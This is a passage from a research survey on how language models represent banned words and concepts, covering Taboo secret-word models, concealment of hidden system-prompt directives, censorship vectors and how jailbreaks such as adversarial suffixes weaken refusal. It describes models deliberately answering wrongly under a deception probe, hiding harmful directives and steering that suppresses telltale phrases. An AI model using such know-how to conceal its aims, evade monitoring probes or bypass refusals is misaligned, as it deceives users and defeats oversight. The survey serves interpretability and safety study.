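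Measuring activations on text unrelated to the concept avoids some of these problems. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) asked nine of Anthropic's Claude models to write out a given sentence. The prompt also told the model either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as aquariums, while writing. The output was meant to be the same in both cases, so any difference in the activations would come from the instruction.

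To measure the concept, Lindsey first computed a concept vector for each of 50 words:

v = (activation for "Tell me about aquariums") − (average activation for the same request with other words)

Both activations come from the token just before the model's answer. The cosine between v and the activation at each token of the copied sentence measures how strongly the concept is present there. Cosines with the vectors of unrelated words serve as a baseline.

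In every model, the concept's strength in the activations was above the baseline when the model was told to think about it, and lower when it was told not to. In most models, it stayed above the baseline even when the model was told not to think about it. The difference between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the network. By the final layer, the concept had returned to the baseline in newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1 but was still detectable in older ones.

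The gap became much smaller or disappeared when Lindsey replaced the instructions with remarks such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", so it is not just a response to a negative word near the concept. But all these prompts name the concept and none contains the baseline words, so a score above the baseline under "don't think" could again come from the mention of the concept.

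A replication on Gemma 3 27B, published on a research forum, added the missing condition, a prompt that asked for the sentence without mentioning the concept. Telling the model not to think about the concept made it barely stronger in the activations than not mentioning it. This increase was at most a tenth of the increase from telling the model to think about the concept. Both increases were small compared with the spread of cosines for unrelated words.

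A tool also translated activations into written descriptions, and another language model rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the concept. The average rating was 54.4 for "think", 1.2 for "don't think" and 0.04 for no mention. The highest token rating in each sentence averaged 91.4, 10.3 and 0.2, respectively. So the instruction not to think about a concept left occasional traces of it, but far less than the cosines in Claude might suggest.

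Gemma also treated "don't think" as a ban on the word. It changed only four of 2,500 sentences in that condition, and all four originals expressed the concept. For example, it wrote "covered with white" instead of "covered with snow" when told not to think about snow. Under "think", it changed 712 sentences, mostly by adding the concept. The author removed these pairs from the comparison, which probably reduced the measured effect of "think".

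A second forum replication covered 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. Its baseline was the range of cosines for unrelated concept vectors. Every model scored above the baseline for "think". Scores for "don't think" were close to the baseline, though often slightly positive. The gap between the two showed no clear trend with model size and appeared even in a model with less than a billion parameters, which suggests a fairly simple mechanism.

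A follow-up experiment tested whether a concept could be made unreadable when the task depended on it. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B were instructed to answer some questions wrongly on purpose while a deception probe monitored them. Additional instructions to suppress the deception signal did not lower the probe's performance beyond noise, and the models went on answering wrongly. This may be because a model has to represent what it is doing to give deliberately wrong answers, whereas it can copy a sentence without representing aquariums.

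### A stronger trace in Claude

A different tool, the Jacobian lens, detected more of the unwanted concept in newer Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* as a refinement of the logit lens. Before converting a middle-layer activation into words, the Jacobian lens applies an estimate, averaged over many texts, of how the remaining layers would transform that activation. It then ranks the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later.

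The researchers again had models copy unrelated text. The concept almost never topped the ranking when the prompt gave no instruction about it. Telling a model to ignore the concept made it appear in some trials, though far fewer than telling the model to focus on it. The researchers compare this with the white bear effect in people. However, merely mentioning the concept could raise it almost as much as telling the model to focus on it. This is direct evidence that the mention itself activates the concept, and it implies that telling the model to ignore the concept reduces that activation.

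"Don't think about X" suppressed the concept less than phrasings based on "ignore". In a separate experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 40 concepts, the concept reached the top five words at some point in nearly every trial, whether the prompt told the model to think about it or not to think about it.

In Gemma, by contrast, the concept was nearly absent. Different ways of measuring probably explain part of the difference. In Claude, a sentence counted as a success if the concept appeared once, at any token and in any of a wide range of layers, while most of the Gemma figures are averages. But Gemma's highest rating per sentence was also low, so the models may really differ.

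### Secrets that come from training

Cywiński and colleagues trained models, known as Taboo models, to hint at a secret word that appears in neither the prompt nor the training conversations. This avoids the problem that a word may be readable in the activations only because the text mentions it. The researchers also wanted the models not to confirm the word even after a correct guess.

To recover the word, they had each model respond to ten prompts and applied the logit lens at layer 32 of 42. They averaged each token's probability over the whole response and removed any tokens the model had written. The most probable remaining tokens were the guesses. The table shows the share of models for which each method found the word in at least one of the ten attempts.

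| Method | One guess | Five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | not tested |
| Logit lens | 35% | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 35% | 55% |
| Another language model reading the hints | 95% | not tested |

The word could therefore often be read from the activations, but it could be identified more reliably from the hints. Its probability tended to peak at tokens such as "a" and "the", where a noun could come next. The Gemma 3 replication found the same pattern for concepts the model was prompted to think about. In a model whose secret word was "smile", the word was most probable around layers 30 to 37 and then dropped out of the prediction, much as banned words do in the last layers of Qwen2.5.

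The way these models are trained may make their secret unusually easy to find. In their follow-up, Cywiński and colleagues mixed the Taboo conversations with ten times as much ordinary chat. The models in an earlier draft were trained without the ordinary chat and learned activation patterns biased towards the secret, which made recovering it from the activations "unrealistically effective". The 20 original models may have the same bias, since their training data consisted of hint conversations.

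With the new models, information from the activations still helped a small language model guess the word when the prompts asked for hints, but it was largely useless when they asked for the word directly. The researchers explain that a model can refuse a direct question without accessing the word, so the word may be absent from many of those responses. A model can evidently follow a trained ban without keeping the banned word active all the time.

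*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for the secret word outside the hints themselves in 21 Taboo models. It divides activations into regions, using only the two fixed template tokens at the start of each assistant turn. The paper runs the original Gemma model on the same transcripts and keeps the regions that contain activations from the Taboo model but none from the original. It then compares each region's average activation with the embeddings of all the words in the vocabulary. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one region had the secret word among its four closest tokens, and in 12 it was the closest.

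Comparing the two models on identical text is a useful control because the transcripts contain earlier hints, from which even the original model might infer the word. A region that such inferences produced in the original would not count. The concern about narrow training remains, because any bias that fine-tuning added would also be absent from the original.

### Does the probe recognise the word or the model?

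The highest accuracy comes from *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026). The researchers trained 20 Taboo versions of Qwen3-8B, four for each of the words leaf, moon, wave, flag and book. Some gave helpful hints and others refused to reveal anything, and half of each kind were also trained on ordinary conversations. The researchers averaged the activations over each response and trained probes to identify which of the five words the model was hiding, or whether it was the original model, so chance accuracy was 16.7%.

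The probes were at least 98% accurate at all three layers tested, even when the prompt was an arithmetic question. When the researchers forced the models to give neutral replies such as "I understand", accuracy was 100%. These results do not necessarily show that a model hiding the word "moon" represents the moon while multiplying 15 by 27.

Bersia and Gaintseva warn against this conclusion. They split the examples at random, so responses from the same fine-tuned model appeared in both the training and the test data. Each round of fine-tuning changes a model's activations in many ways unrelated to its secret word, so a probe could learn to recognise each of the four "moon" models without detecting the concept of the moon. They therefore describe the result as a reliable signature of each model that correlates with its word.

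A further test partly addresses this. The researchers trained probes on one type of model and one kind of prompt, then tested them on the others. For any given word, each type of model was a separate fine-tuned copy, so a probe tested on a new type could not succeed by relying on features specific to the copy it was trained on. They report that the probes transferred across many of these conditions. This supports the idea that the activations reflect the word, or at least something shared by models trained on the same word. However, the test did not include off-topic prompts, where the evidence for an active concept is weakest.

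Other methods also detected much less on those prompts. The researchers subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's and applied the logit lens to the difference. The secret word ranked high when a helpful model was giving hints, but lower on refusals and off-topic answers, in some cases close to the level for shuffled labels.

A similar contrast appeared with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For hints from the helpful models, the logit lens near the end of the oracle's own layers gave the secret word a median rank of 3 or better for all five words. For off-topic answers, the median ranks were between 1,411 and about 62,000. The simplest interpretation is that a Taboo model carries some trace of its training everywhere but mainly represents the secret word strongly when it is using that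 word.

Failing to read the word doesn't prove that it is absent, though. In one comparison of models that gave helpful hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the secret word in 94% of cases. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained an oracle on a model hiding the same word as the one they tested, it named the word in only 35%. Linear probes still detected the concept inside such oracles, even though it didn't reach their answers.

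### The concept and the ban

A method can detect a banned concept in the activations without detecting that the concept is banned. A probe built to detect white bears gave similar scores at the concept's own tokens whether the prompt banned white bears or asked for them. The logit lens finds "smile" in a Taboo model, but it could find the same word in a model about to say it.

In their experiment with 40 concepts, Gurnee and colleagues found that the prohibition changed which other words appeared in the Jacobian lens while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was copying the sentence. Under "don't think", words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. Neither ever appeared under "think", although the concept itself almost always appeared under both instructions. In the base model, the rates under "don't think" were 17% for the "fail" words and 30% for "damn".

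Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as a sign that the model has detected its failure to suppress the thought. They caution that they have not shown this, because the words could be a general response to the instruction. Comparing these trials with ones in which suppression succeeds would help distinguish the two explanations, but suppression rarely succeeded with these prompts. The words are not tied to a particular concept, and the experiment did not test whether they help the model keep anything out of its output.

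Another candidate is a signal for relevance. Lindsey suggests that an instruction to think about something might tag certain tokens as worth attending to, and that attention heads then respond to the tag. An instruction not to think about it would have the opposite effect. This would fit the finding that "ignore" suppresses a concept better than an outright prohibition does. However, such a tag would mark a concept as irrelevant rather than forbidden, so a model could use it for any distracting detail.

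The Taboo probes do not isolate a ban either. They separated the original Qwen model perfectly from the 20 fine-tuned ones, but they could have detected the effects of fine-tuning on a word game rather than secrecy, since the fine-tuned models share both. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to train matching models that learn the same word but are free to say it. For bans in prompts, the equivalent is to keep the concept and wording as similar as possible, change only whether the model may express the concept, and check whether the resulting difference is the same for other concepts.

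## Is there a direction that means "this is forbidden"?

No published experiment appears to have looked directly for a direction that marks a word as banned, whatever the word is. Wang et al. and Rana each traced the suppression of banned words to particular parts of the network, not to a direction that different bans share. The closest evidence comes from research on vectors for excluding single words, reasoning models told to conceal their instructions, and political topics that developers trained their models to avoid.

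### What would count as a forbidden direction?

A direction that means "this is forbidden" should generalise to words that weren't used to find it. If researchers compute it from bans on Paris, bears and tulips, it should also be active when a prompt bans violins. It should differ from each word's concept vector, or it would only show which word the prompt mentions. Adding it should make a model avoid a word it would otherwise say, and ablating it should make bans fail more often.

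The addition test is harder to design for bans than for refusal, because a direction common to all bans can't specify which word to avoid. The direction might mark the banned word's own tokens. In that case, adding it to the tokens of "Paris" in a prompt that merely mentions Paris should make the model avoid only that word. Or it might act at the token before the answer, turning on suppression of whichever word other parts of the network have selected. An experiment that adds the direction in only one of these places could miss its effect.

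A forbidden direction, if one exists, could be unrelated to both the refusal and harmfulness directions, because an instruction like "Do not say Paris" involves no harm and usually no refusal.

### Vectors for excluding a word

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) computed a separate exclusion vector for each banned word. They took requests with and without an instruction to keep the word out of the answer, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, and averaged the differences over several requests.

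Adding the vectors made the model more likely to say the banned word, because the vectors themselves gave that word a high score when the researchers converted them into scores for words, as the logit lens does. The researchers therefore computed vectors from instructions to include a word, using 20 examples per word, and subtracted those instead. In Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the use of unwanted words whether or not the prompt also banned them. In one example, a model told not to use the word "step" still wrote "By following these steps". With steering, it wrote "By following this comprehensive guide" instead.

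Subtracting an inclusion vector doesn't require any mark for "forbidden", since it simply pushes the model away from one word. But the failure of the exclusion vectors doesn't show that there is no such mark. Suppose that an activation is a sum of parts:

word absent: b

word mentioned neutrally: b + c

word banned: b + c + f

Here b comes from the rest of the prompt, c is the word's concept vector, and f is the hypothetical forbidden direction multiplied by some strength. Subtracting "absent" from "banned" gives the exclusion vector, c + f. If c has length 10, f has length 2 and the two are perpendicular, the exclusion vector has a cosine of 0.98 with c, so adding it would mostly promote the word. The exclusion vectors for two words with perpendicular concept vectors would have a cosine of only 0.04, even though both contain the same f.

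Averaging over many words would help isolate f. With 100 such words, the concept part of the average shrinks from 10 to 1 while f stays at 2, and the average has a cosine of 0.89 with f. Real concept vectors overlap, and some of that overlap would survive the averaging. Subtracting the neutral mention of each word instead would remove c for every word. Stolfo and colleagues kept their vectors separate because they wanted to control individual words, so their experiment could not have revealed a shared f.

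The Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues has a similar gap. They picked the autoencoder feature for each forbidden word by giving Gemma 3 4B the Italian for "The forbidden word is", followed by the word itself. A feature for being forbidden might well have been active too, but the method keeps only the strongest feature, which will usually represent the word itself. An easy first test would be to repeat the search with "The permitted word is" and look for features whose activation differs between the two prompts on most of the 194 cards.

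Candussio and colleagues also blocked the forbidden words from outside the network, by making their tokens impossible to select. Gemma's descriptions then followed the rules 98.5% of the time with a fixed list of blocked tokens, and 96.4% with a filter that checked each word as the model wrote it. Both filters worked better than a ban in the prompt, although neither needs the model to represent anything as forbidden. A high compliance rate alone is therefore not evidence that the model has a direction meaning "this is forbidden".

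Steering features seemed to leave the descriptions more informative than prompting did. When Gemma guessed the target word from a description, its ten most likely guesses included the right word for 21.1% of the steered descriptions and 11.3% of the prompted ones. Some of that advantage may arise because the steered descriptions broke the rules more often, and forbidden words make good clues. Blocking that checked each word reached 17.0%, which suggests that rule-breaking does not explain all of the advantage.

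*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more direct way to look for the ban in models trained to hide a word. The method translates activations into written descriptions and searches them for a list of phrases. Some phrases, such as "not allowed to", concern the ban, but others, such as "guessing game" and "clue", concern the game. A match could therefore show only that the activations represent the game. Counting the two kinds separately would make this a better test for the ban.

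### A ban on mentioning instructions

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment on concealment. In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) gave reasoning models system prompts, which are instructions that the user doesn't see. Each prompt contained a hidden directive, either harmless, such as favouring index funds, or harmful, such as favouring a risky portfolio of a few stocks. The prompt also banned phrases such as "based on my instructions" and "system prompt".

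The models often broke the ban in their written reasoning. Qwen3-14B did so in 29.5% of cases with a harmless directive and 43.4% with a harmful one. A further analysis suggested that the difference came less from harm than from the directive's conflict with the expert persona in the prompt. Another language model read the harmful cases in which the researchers' phrase detector had found no violation, and it could still name the directive's specific aim in 82% of them.

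To measure how the ban changes activations, the researchers wrote pairs of system prompts that differed only in whether they contained the ban. They averaged the activation differences over 40 pairs with harmless directives and, separately, over 40 with harmful ones. In MiniMax-M2.5, the two resulting directions had a cosine of 0.804 at the first token of the reasoning, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Directions from two halves of the same set of pairs had cosines of only 0.82 to 0.88, which is the ceiling for that smaller sample size. The harmless and harmful directions had a cosine of 0.723 at that size, so a minor part of the shift depends on the kind of directive. In Qwen3-14B, the cosine was 0.970 and the ceiling was 0.985.

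Steering along the direction also changed behaviour. Steering MiniMax-M2.5 towards concealment cut the share of reasoning texts with telltale phrases from 43.8% to 21.9%, and the model kept following the hidden directives. Steering the other way, in prompts that contained the ban, made the model recite instructions it had been concealing. The effect in Qwen3-14B was much smaller. At the highest strength, the share fell from 7.5% to 6.5%, while a random vector of the same size raised it to 12.5%. Most of the gap between the two vectors therefore comes from the increase caused by the random vector, although the overall trend across strengths was statistically significant.

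This direction may be specific to one ban rather than a general one for "this is forbidden", because every pair contains essentially the same ban and only the directive varies. The high cosines show that this ban shifts the activations in much the same way whatever the model is hiding, but not whether bans on different words would do so. The prompts without the ban also lack its mention of system prompts and instructions, so the direction partly reflects those words. Steering backwards along it promoted tokens such as "System", and Shi and colleagues interpret it as "do not reference the system prompt".

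Adding this direction suppressed the banned phrases, whereas adding the exclusion vectors promoted the banned words. Where the activations were recorded may explain the difference. Stolfo and colleagues recorded them at the end of the prompt, where they might still mainly reflect the words the model had just read. Shi and colleagues recorded them once the reasoning had begun, and steered at layer 44 of 62. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* also found that a banned concept became less readable in deeper layers. If this explanation is right, a late vector may contain the suppression of specific words, so it would not be a general mark of "this is forbidden" either.

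The experiment gives better evidence that being banned differs from being harmful. The researchers trained a probe on prompts without the ban to tell harmless directives from harmful ones. In all three models tested, the probe then classified every case correctly on prompts with the ban. The shift caused by the ban was also nearly perpendicular (85 to 94 degrees) to the axis separating the two kinds of directive, so it hardly changed how harmful the directive appeared. However, that axis may differ from the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues found, because it comes from instructions to the model rather than requests from users.

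### Is there a general signal for following instructions?

Different bans might share part of a broader signal that the model is going to follow its instructions. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, looked for a dimension that separates prompts whose instructions a model then follows from those whose instructions it breaks. They found one that worked on new tasks but not on new kinds of instruction. A dimension found without using instructions to avoid certain keywords predicted success on those instructions at close to chance.

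Moving activations along the dimension made models follow instructions more often than random changes did, so the dimension influences behaviour. But it seems to depend more on how a prompt is phrased than on how difficult the instruction is. Heo and colleagues were also predicting whether the model would succeed rather than detecting a ban, and a model can represent a ban and still break it. Their result makes a universal signal for compliance less likely, but it is weak evidence about whether bans on different words have something in common.

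### Do topics banned by training use the refusal direction?

Some models are trained to avoid topics that are politically sensitive in China, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. These topics need not be harmful, so they help to distinguish "forbidden" from "dangerous".

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) studied three versions of Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. These models are meant to write out their reasoning before they answer, but they often skipped this step on sensitive topics. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter version.

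| Prompts | Refused | Skipped the reasoning | Refused and skipped the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politically sensitive | 32.4% | 75.3% | 31.5% |
| Harmful | 23.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Harmless | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

The model skipped reasoning in 97% of its refusals of sensitive prompts, compared with about a fifth of its refusals of harmful prompts. It also answered many sensitive prompts without reasoning, and those answers often followed the Chinese government's position. Training seems to have produced a response to political topics that differs from ordinary refusal.

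Cyberey and Evans then computed a "thought suppression" vector, weighting each prompt's activation by how strongly the model favoured ending its reasoning immediately over continuing it. Sensitive prompts projected furthest along the vector, followed by harmful and then harmless ones. Setting the projection to a neutral value made the model about equally likely to reason or not, and steering further in the same direction restored the reasoning. In one example, the model then listed reasons why the Tiananmen killings are a taboo subject.

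The behaviour suggests a separate mechanism but doesn't establish one, because the vector controls whether the model skips its reasoning, and a model could skip it for reasons unrelated to any ban. The main results also don't include a direct comparison between this vector and the refusal vector that Cyberey and Evans computed from harmful and harmless prompts for other models.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared a political direction, computed from 24 sensitive prompts and 24 matched controls, with a safety direction, computed from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In four of five models, the two were close to perpendicular at nearly every depth. In the fifth, GLM-4-9B, their cosine was 0.93 in early layers and about −0.07 in late ones. The early-layer cosine dropped to 0.16 with a broader set of political prompts, so the match depended on the choice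 of prompts.

A cosine near zero doesn't prove that two directions work separately. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, computed refusal vectors by three methods and applied them at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet they acted through largely the same connections in later layers. A set of connections that carried one vector's effect also carried most of the others'. A political direction might similarly act through the connections that produce refusal, even if its cosine with the refusal direction is low.

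Ablation could answer this question, but Frank's results conflict. Frank writes that ablating the safety direction in Qwen3-8B removes political censorship. But in the detailed breakdown of 48 responses after ablation, 35% were still refusals, 23% were evasive and none was fully accurate. The responses cover several ablation strengths, which may explain some of the conflict. Frank also treats a shared refusal circuit as an open hypothesis.

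To ablate the political direction, Frank's formula subtracts α times the component along it, where ordinary ablation has α = 1. In Qwen3-8B, most refusals persisted at α = 2 and disappeared at α = 8, which turns a component of 1 into −7. This steers the model in the opposite direction, so it doesn't show that the ban depended on the original component. The answers at α = 8 were mostly wrong, and 39% of them described a different event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. The direction must therefore have carried much of the topic as well as any signal that it was forbidden.

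Frank reports cleaner results in three other models, which gave mostly accurate answers after the intervention, but these models had censored little to begin with. In a panel of 32 responses, evasive answers fell from six to four and accurate ones rose from 15 to 17.

Probes trained on five sensitive topics probably learned to detect sensitive Chinese politics rather than whether a topic is forbidden. They recognised a sixth topic with 94 to 100% accuracy in eight models. Accuracy was 99% even in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which Frank considers free of political censorship. The test needed a new topic because even probes trained on randomly shuffled labels were perfect on their training prompts. Steering generalised poorly across topics. A direction from eight topics lowered refusals in Qwen3-8B only from 23.6% to about 18.4%, while one from Tiananmen prompts had removed nearly all refusals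 on that topic.

Some trained bans hardly involve refusal. Qwen3.5-4B answered all 16 of Frank's sensitive prompts in Chinese, and an AI judge gave the answers the highest possible score for following the official line. The refusal direction probably doesn't explain these answers, since the model doesn't refuse.

The refusal vector may also be unsuited to banning single words. When Cheng and colleagues froze every attention pattern at its unsteered values, refusal steering lost only 8.83% of its performance, so the vector seems to change the information that attention heads pass on more than the tokens they attend to. Llama-2, by contrast, relied heavily on attention to find the word it had to suppress. When Cheng and colleagues converted some heads' outputs from the refusal vector into words, the results included "forbidden" and "prohibited". That hints at a link between refusal and prohibition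 in general, although such words are also common in refusals.

### Verdicts

The table separates what researchers have looked for without finding from what they haven't yet tested.

| Property | Nearest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Works on new banned words | Political probes recognise new topics, even in a model that doesn't censor them | Not yet tested for words |
| Differs from each word's concept vector | Stolfo and colleagues' exclusion vectors strongly promote the banned word | Not found in vectors for single words; not yet tested with mention controlled |
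| Adding it produces avoidance | Shi and colleagues' direction suppresses references to instructions | Found for one ban; not yet tested for a direction common to many |
| Ablating it weakens bans | Steering backwards along the same direction reveals concealed instructions | Not yet tested by ordinary ablation |
| Matches the refusal direction | Frank's political and safety directions are nearly perpendicular in four of five models | Mostly not found for political topics; not yet tested for word bans |
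| Matches the harmfulness direction | A ban on mentioning instructions hardly changes how harmful the directive appears | Not found for that ban; not yet tested for word bans |

### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal, and no published study appears to have carried it out. It uses many words, each of which is the natural answer to some question. For "What is the capital of France?", the prompt would add one of these sentences, or none:

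| Condition | Added text |
|---|---|
| Banned | Do not say Paris. |
| Required | Be sure to say Paris. |
| Mentioned neutrally | A friend just said Paris. |
| Absent | (nothing) |
| Another word banned | Do not say Rome. A friend just said Paris. |

Every sentence that names Paris ends with that word, to keep it equally close to the end of the prompt. The last condition needs a matching version with the cities swapped: "A friend just said Rome. Do not say Paris." Both versions contain a ban, a neutral mention and the same two cities, but they ban different cities. A genuine tag on banned words has to reflect that difference.

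The candidate direction is the difference between the mean activation when a word is banned and the mean when it is mentioned neutrally, averaged over all the words used to find it. Researchers would compute it twice, at the word's own tokens to look for a tag and at the token before the answer to look for a switch. Mann and colleagues also compared different framings of the same concept, but for a direction to mean "forbidden", the difference has to hold across words.

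The number of words used to find the direction can change the result. With eight pairs of safety prompts, Frank found a cosine of 0.83 between the political and safety directions in Yi-1.5-9B, but with 120 pairs it was 0.06. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs. A reasonable plan would use 100 words to find the direction and another 100 to test it. The test set should include whole categories that are missing from the first set, such as musical instruments. It should also include new phrasings, such as "leave out" and "avoid", to check whether the direction reflects only the words "do not".

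For the addition test, researchers would add the direction, at the strength a real ban produces, to prompts that mention the word neutrally. For the ablation test, they would use prompts that ban the word and set the activations' projection onto the direction to its average for neutral mentions, instead of zero. They would repeat both tests with random directions of equal size. They would mainly measure the probability of the word, and would also measure the probabilities of other words to check that the model still answers normally. The test words should be words the model would probably say without a ban.

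If the direction tracks whichever word is banned in the paired prompts, and both interventions work on new words, the model has a direction that means "this is forbidden". If "Paris" projects just as far along the direction when only "Rome" is banned, the direction represents that the prompt contains a ban, and another mechanism has to select the banned word.

The "required" condition tests whether the direction is specific to banned words. If requiring a word moves its activation the same way as banning it, the direction probably marks any word that an instruction targets. If the direction works on familiar categories but not on new ones, that would suggest several narrower directions.

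The direction might also predict bans accurately while neither intervention has more effect than it would with a random direction. The model would then either represent the ban without using that representation, or have enough other ways to reach the same result to make up for the change.

Researchers could test whether the "forbidden" direction is separate from the refusal direction by ablating each one and measuring its effect on both word bans and refusals of harmful requests. If each ablation weakened both behaviours, they would share a mechanism, even if the two directions had low cosine similarity. The behaviours would be separate if each ablation weakened only the one associated with that direction. Repeating the test with the harmfulness direction in place of the refusal direction would show whether banning a harmless word makes the model represent it as harmful.

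The experiment could also find no shared direction. That would be evidence against one at the layers and tokens measured, but bans could still work without it. An attention head might combine "do not" with whatever word follows and pass on only a signal that lowers that word's score.

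## What does a successful jailbreak change while the model reads the prompt?

While a model reads the prompt, a jailbreak could weaken the representation of the request as harmful, or only stop that representation from leading to a refusal. Researchers have found evidence of both, and the result depends on the kind of attack and on where and how they measure.

### An adversarial suffix

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, usually meaningless to people, that an attacker finds by automated search and adds to the end of a request. Arditi and colleagues analysed one suffix in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their 13 models. They took 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the activations had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction when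 the request appeared alone or with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, the similarity fell to about the level of harmless requests.

The suffix can't have changed the activations on the harmful words, because it comes after them and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In a forum discussion, one of the researchers added that the projection onto the refusal direction is high on the harmful words and drops at the template tokens, just before the answer. The suffix therefore seems to keep the refusal signal from reaching the point where the answer begins.

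The eight attention heads that added most to the refusal direction at the last token normally attended mainly to the request. With the adversarial suffix, their attention shifted from the request to the suffix, and they added much less to the refusal direction.

The researchers did not test whether restoring the original attention would bring back the refusal, and they studied only one suffix in one small model. But the shift in attention may be more general. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2025) in which attention moved away from the harmful request as an attack went on.

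This experiment measured refusal, not harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues point out that Zou and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two results are compatible if harmfulness and refusal have separate directions.

### Vectors from one jailbreak that stop others

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a mechanism common to many attacks. They applied 26 kinds of jailbreak, including persona framings, rewritten requests and adversarial suffixes, to 352 harmful requests. For each kind that worked well on a model, they computed a jailbreak vector:

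v = average of (activation with the jailbreak − activation without it)

Both activations come from the last token of the instruction, at a middle layer. In the four models easiest to jailbreak, the average cosine similarity between the vectors for different jailbreaks was 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the model.

Part of this similarity may come from the method, which computes every vector by subtracting essentially the same average activation, that of the plain requests. If the averages for two jailbreaks and for the plain requests were equally far from a common centre, in three perpendicular directions, the two jailbreak vectors would have a cosine of 0.5 even though the jailbreaks had nothing in common. As a control, the researchers built a vector from requests translated into Italian, which did not jailbreak the models, and its cosines with the jailbreak vectors were much lower. But a translated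 request is still a plain request, so this control doesn't rule out the explanation. A better control would add text of similar length that fails to jailbreak the model.

Steering provides stronger evidence. The researchers took 20 successful examples of most kinds of jailbreak and subtracted each vector from the model's activations while it processed the examples. Without steering, the success rate is 100% because every example had already worked. The table shows the average success rate after steering. For the last column, the researchers removed the part of each vector that lay along a harmfulness direction before subtracting the rest.

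| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without the harmfulness part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5% | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3% | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 71.4% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.3% | 0.0% | 58.3% |

A vector from one kind of attack usually stopped the others too. Even vectors from adversarial suffixes stopped attacks written in ordinary language. Random vectors also stopped 20 to 43% of the jailbreaks, so the results should be compared with the first column, not with 100%. Some of the effect in Qwen may be general damage, because steering lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by up to 16 percentage points. Steering was nearly as effective in the Vicuna models, though it lowered their scores by at most 2.8 points.

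The last column suggests that the jailbreak vectors depend heavily on harmfulness in most of these models. In Vicuna 13B, they beat the random vector by 64 points, but by only 18 after their harmfulness part was removed. In Qwen, the advantage halved. In MPT 7B, it hardly changed, so the jailbreak vectors in that model must work mostly through something else. Ball and colleagues also report results for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, but the last column is identical for the two models, including the standard deviation, so at least one of the entries is probably a copying error.

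### Does the representation of harm fall or survive?

To measure harmfulness directly, Ball and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words. They then subtracted the mean activation for the harmless versions from the mean for the harmful ones to get a harmfulness direction. Without a jailbreak, the activations' cosine similarity with this direction rose quickly towards the end of a harmful request. It was lower there with every successful jailbreak, and the difference was largest in Vicuna 13B and smallest in MPT 7B.

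Jailbreaks don't seem to work simply by hiding harm, because the kinds that lowered harmfulness most were not the most successful. One persona framing worked on about 96% of requests in Qwen1.5 14B with a comparatively small fall in harmfulness.

Zhao and colleagues emphasise the opposite result. They used the score described earlier, which is positive when an activation is closer to refused harmful requests than to accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, where they measure refusal, the scores for jailbreak prompts were negative overall. At the last token of the request, where they measure harmfulness, the scores for some kinds of jailbreak were still high. In slides from a talk, they describe jailbroken prompts in general as ones that the models identify as harmful but do not refuse, but the evidence supports this only for some kinds of jailbreak.

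The disagreement is partly about what counts as a change. Suppose that a plain harmful request scores 0.5 on some measure of harmfulness, a harmless one scores −0.5, and a jailbreak lowers the first score to 0.2. Ball and colleagues report this kind of drop. Zhao and colleagues check whether the request stays on the harmful side of zero, as it does here. Both descriptions would be correct. In their preprint, Zhao and colleagues say that certain jailbreaks work without "reversing" the model's belief that a request is harmful, but in the abstract of the conference version they replace "reversing" with "suppressing". A partial drop is consistent only with the first wording.

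The choice of token may matter as well. Ball and colleagues measured at the end of the instruction, and they knew that Arditi and colleagues had found the decision to refuse in the tags that follow it. Their harmfulness direction could therefore include some refusal. As a check, they computed another direction by averaging over all the tokens of the request. With this direction, jailbreaks lowered harmfulness less in every model except MPT 7B. Part of the original fall may therefore have been a fall in refusal, although averaging over many tokens would also dilute a real change at the end. Ball and colleagues validated their direction by showing that adding it makes models refuse harmless questions. This doesn't show whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal, because Zhao and colleagues got the same effect from their directions for both. The reply inversion task would be a better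 test.

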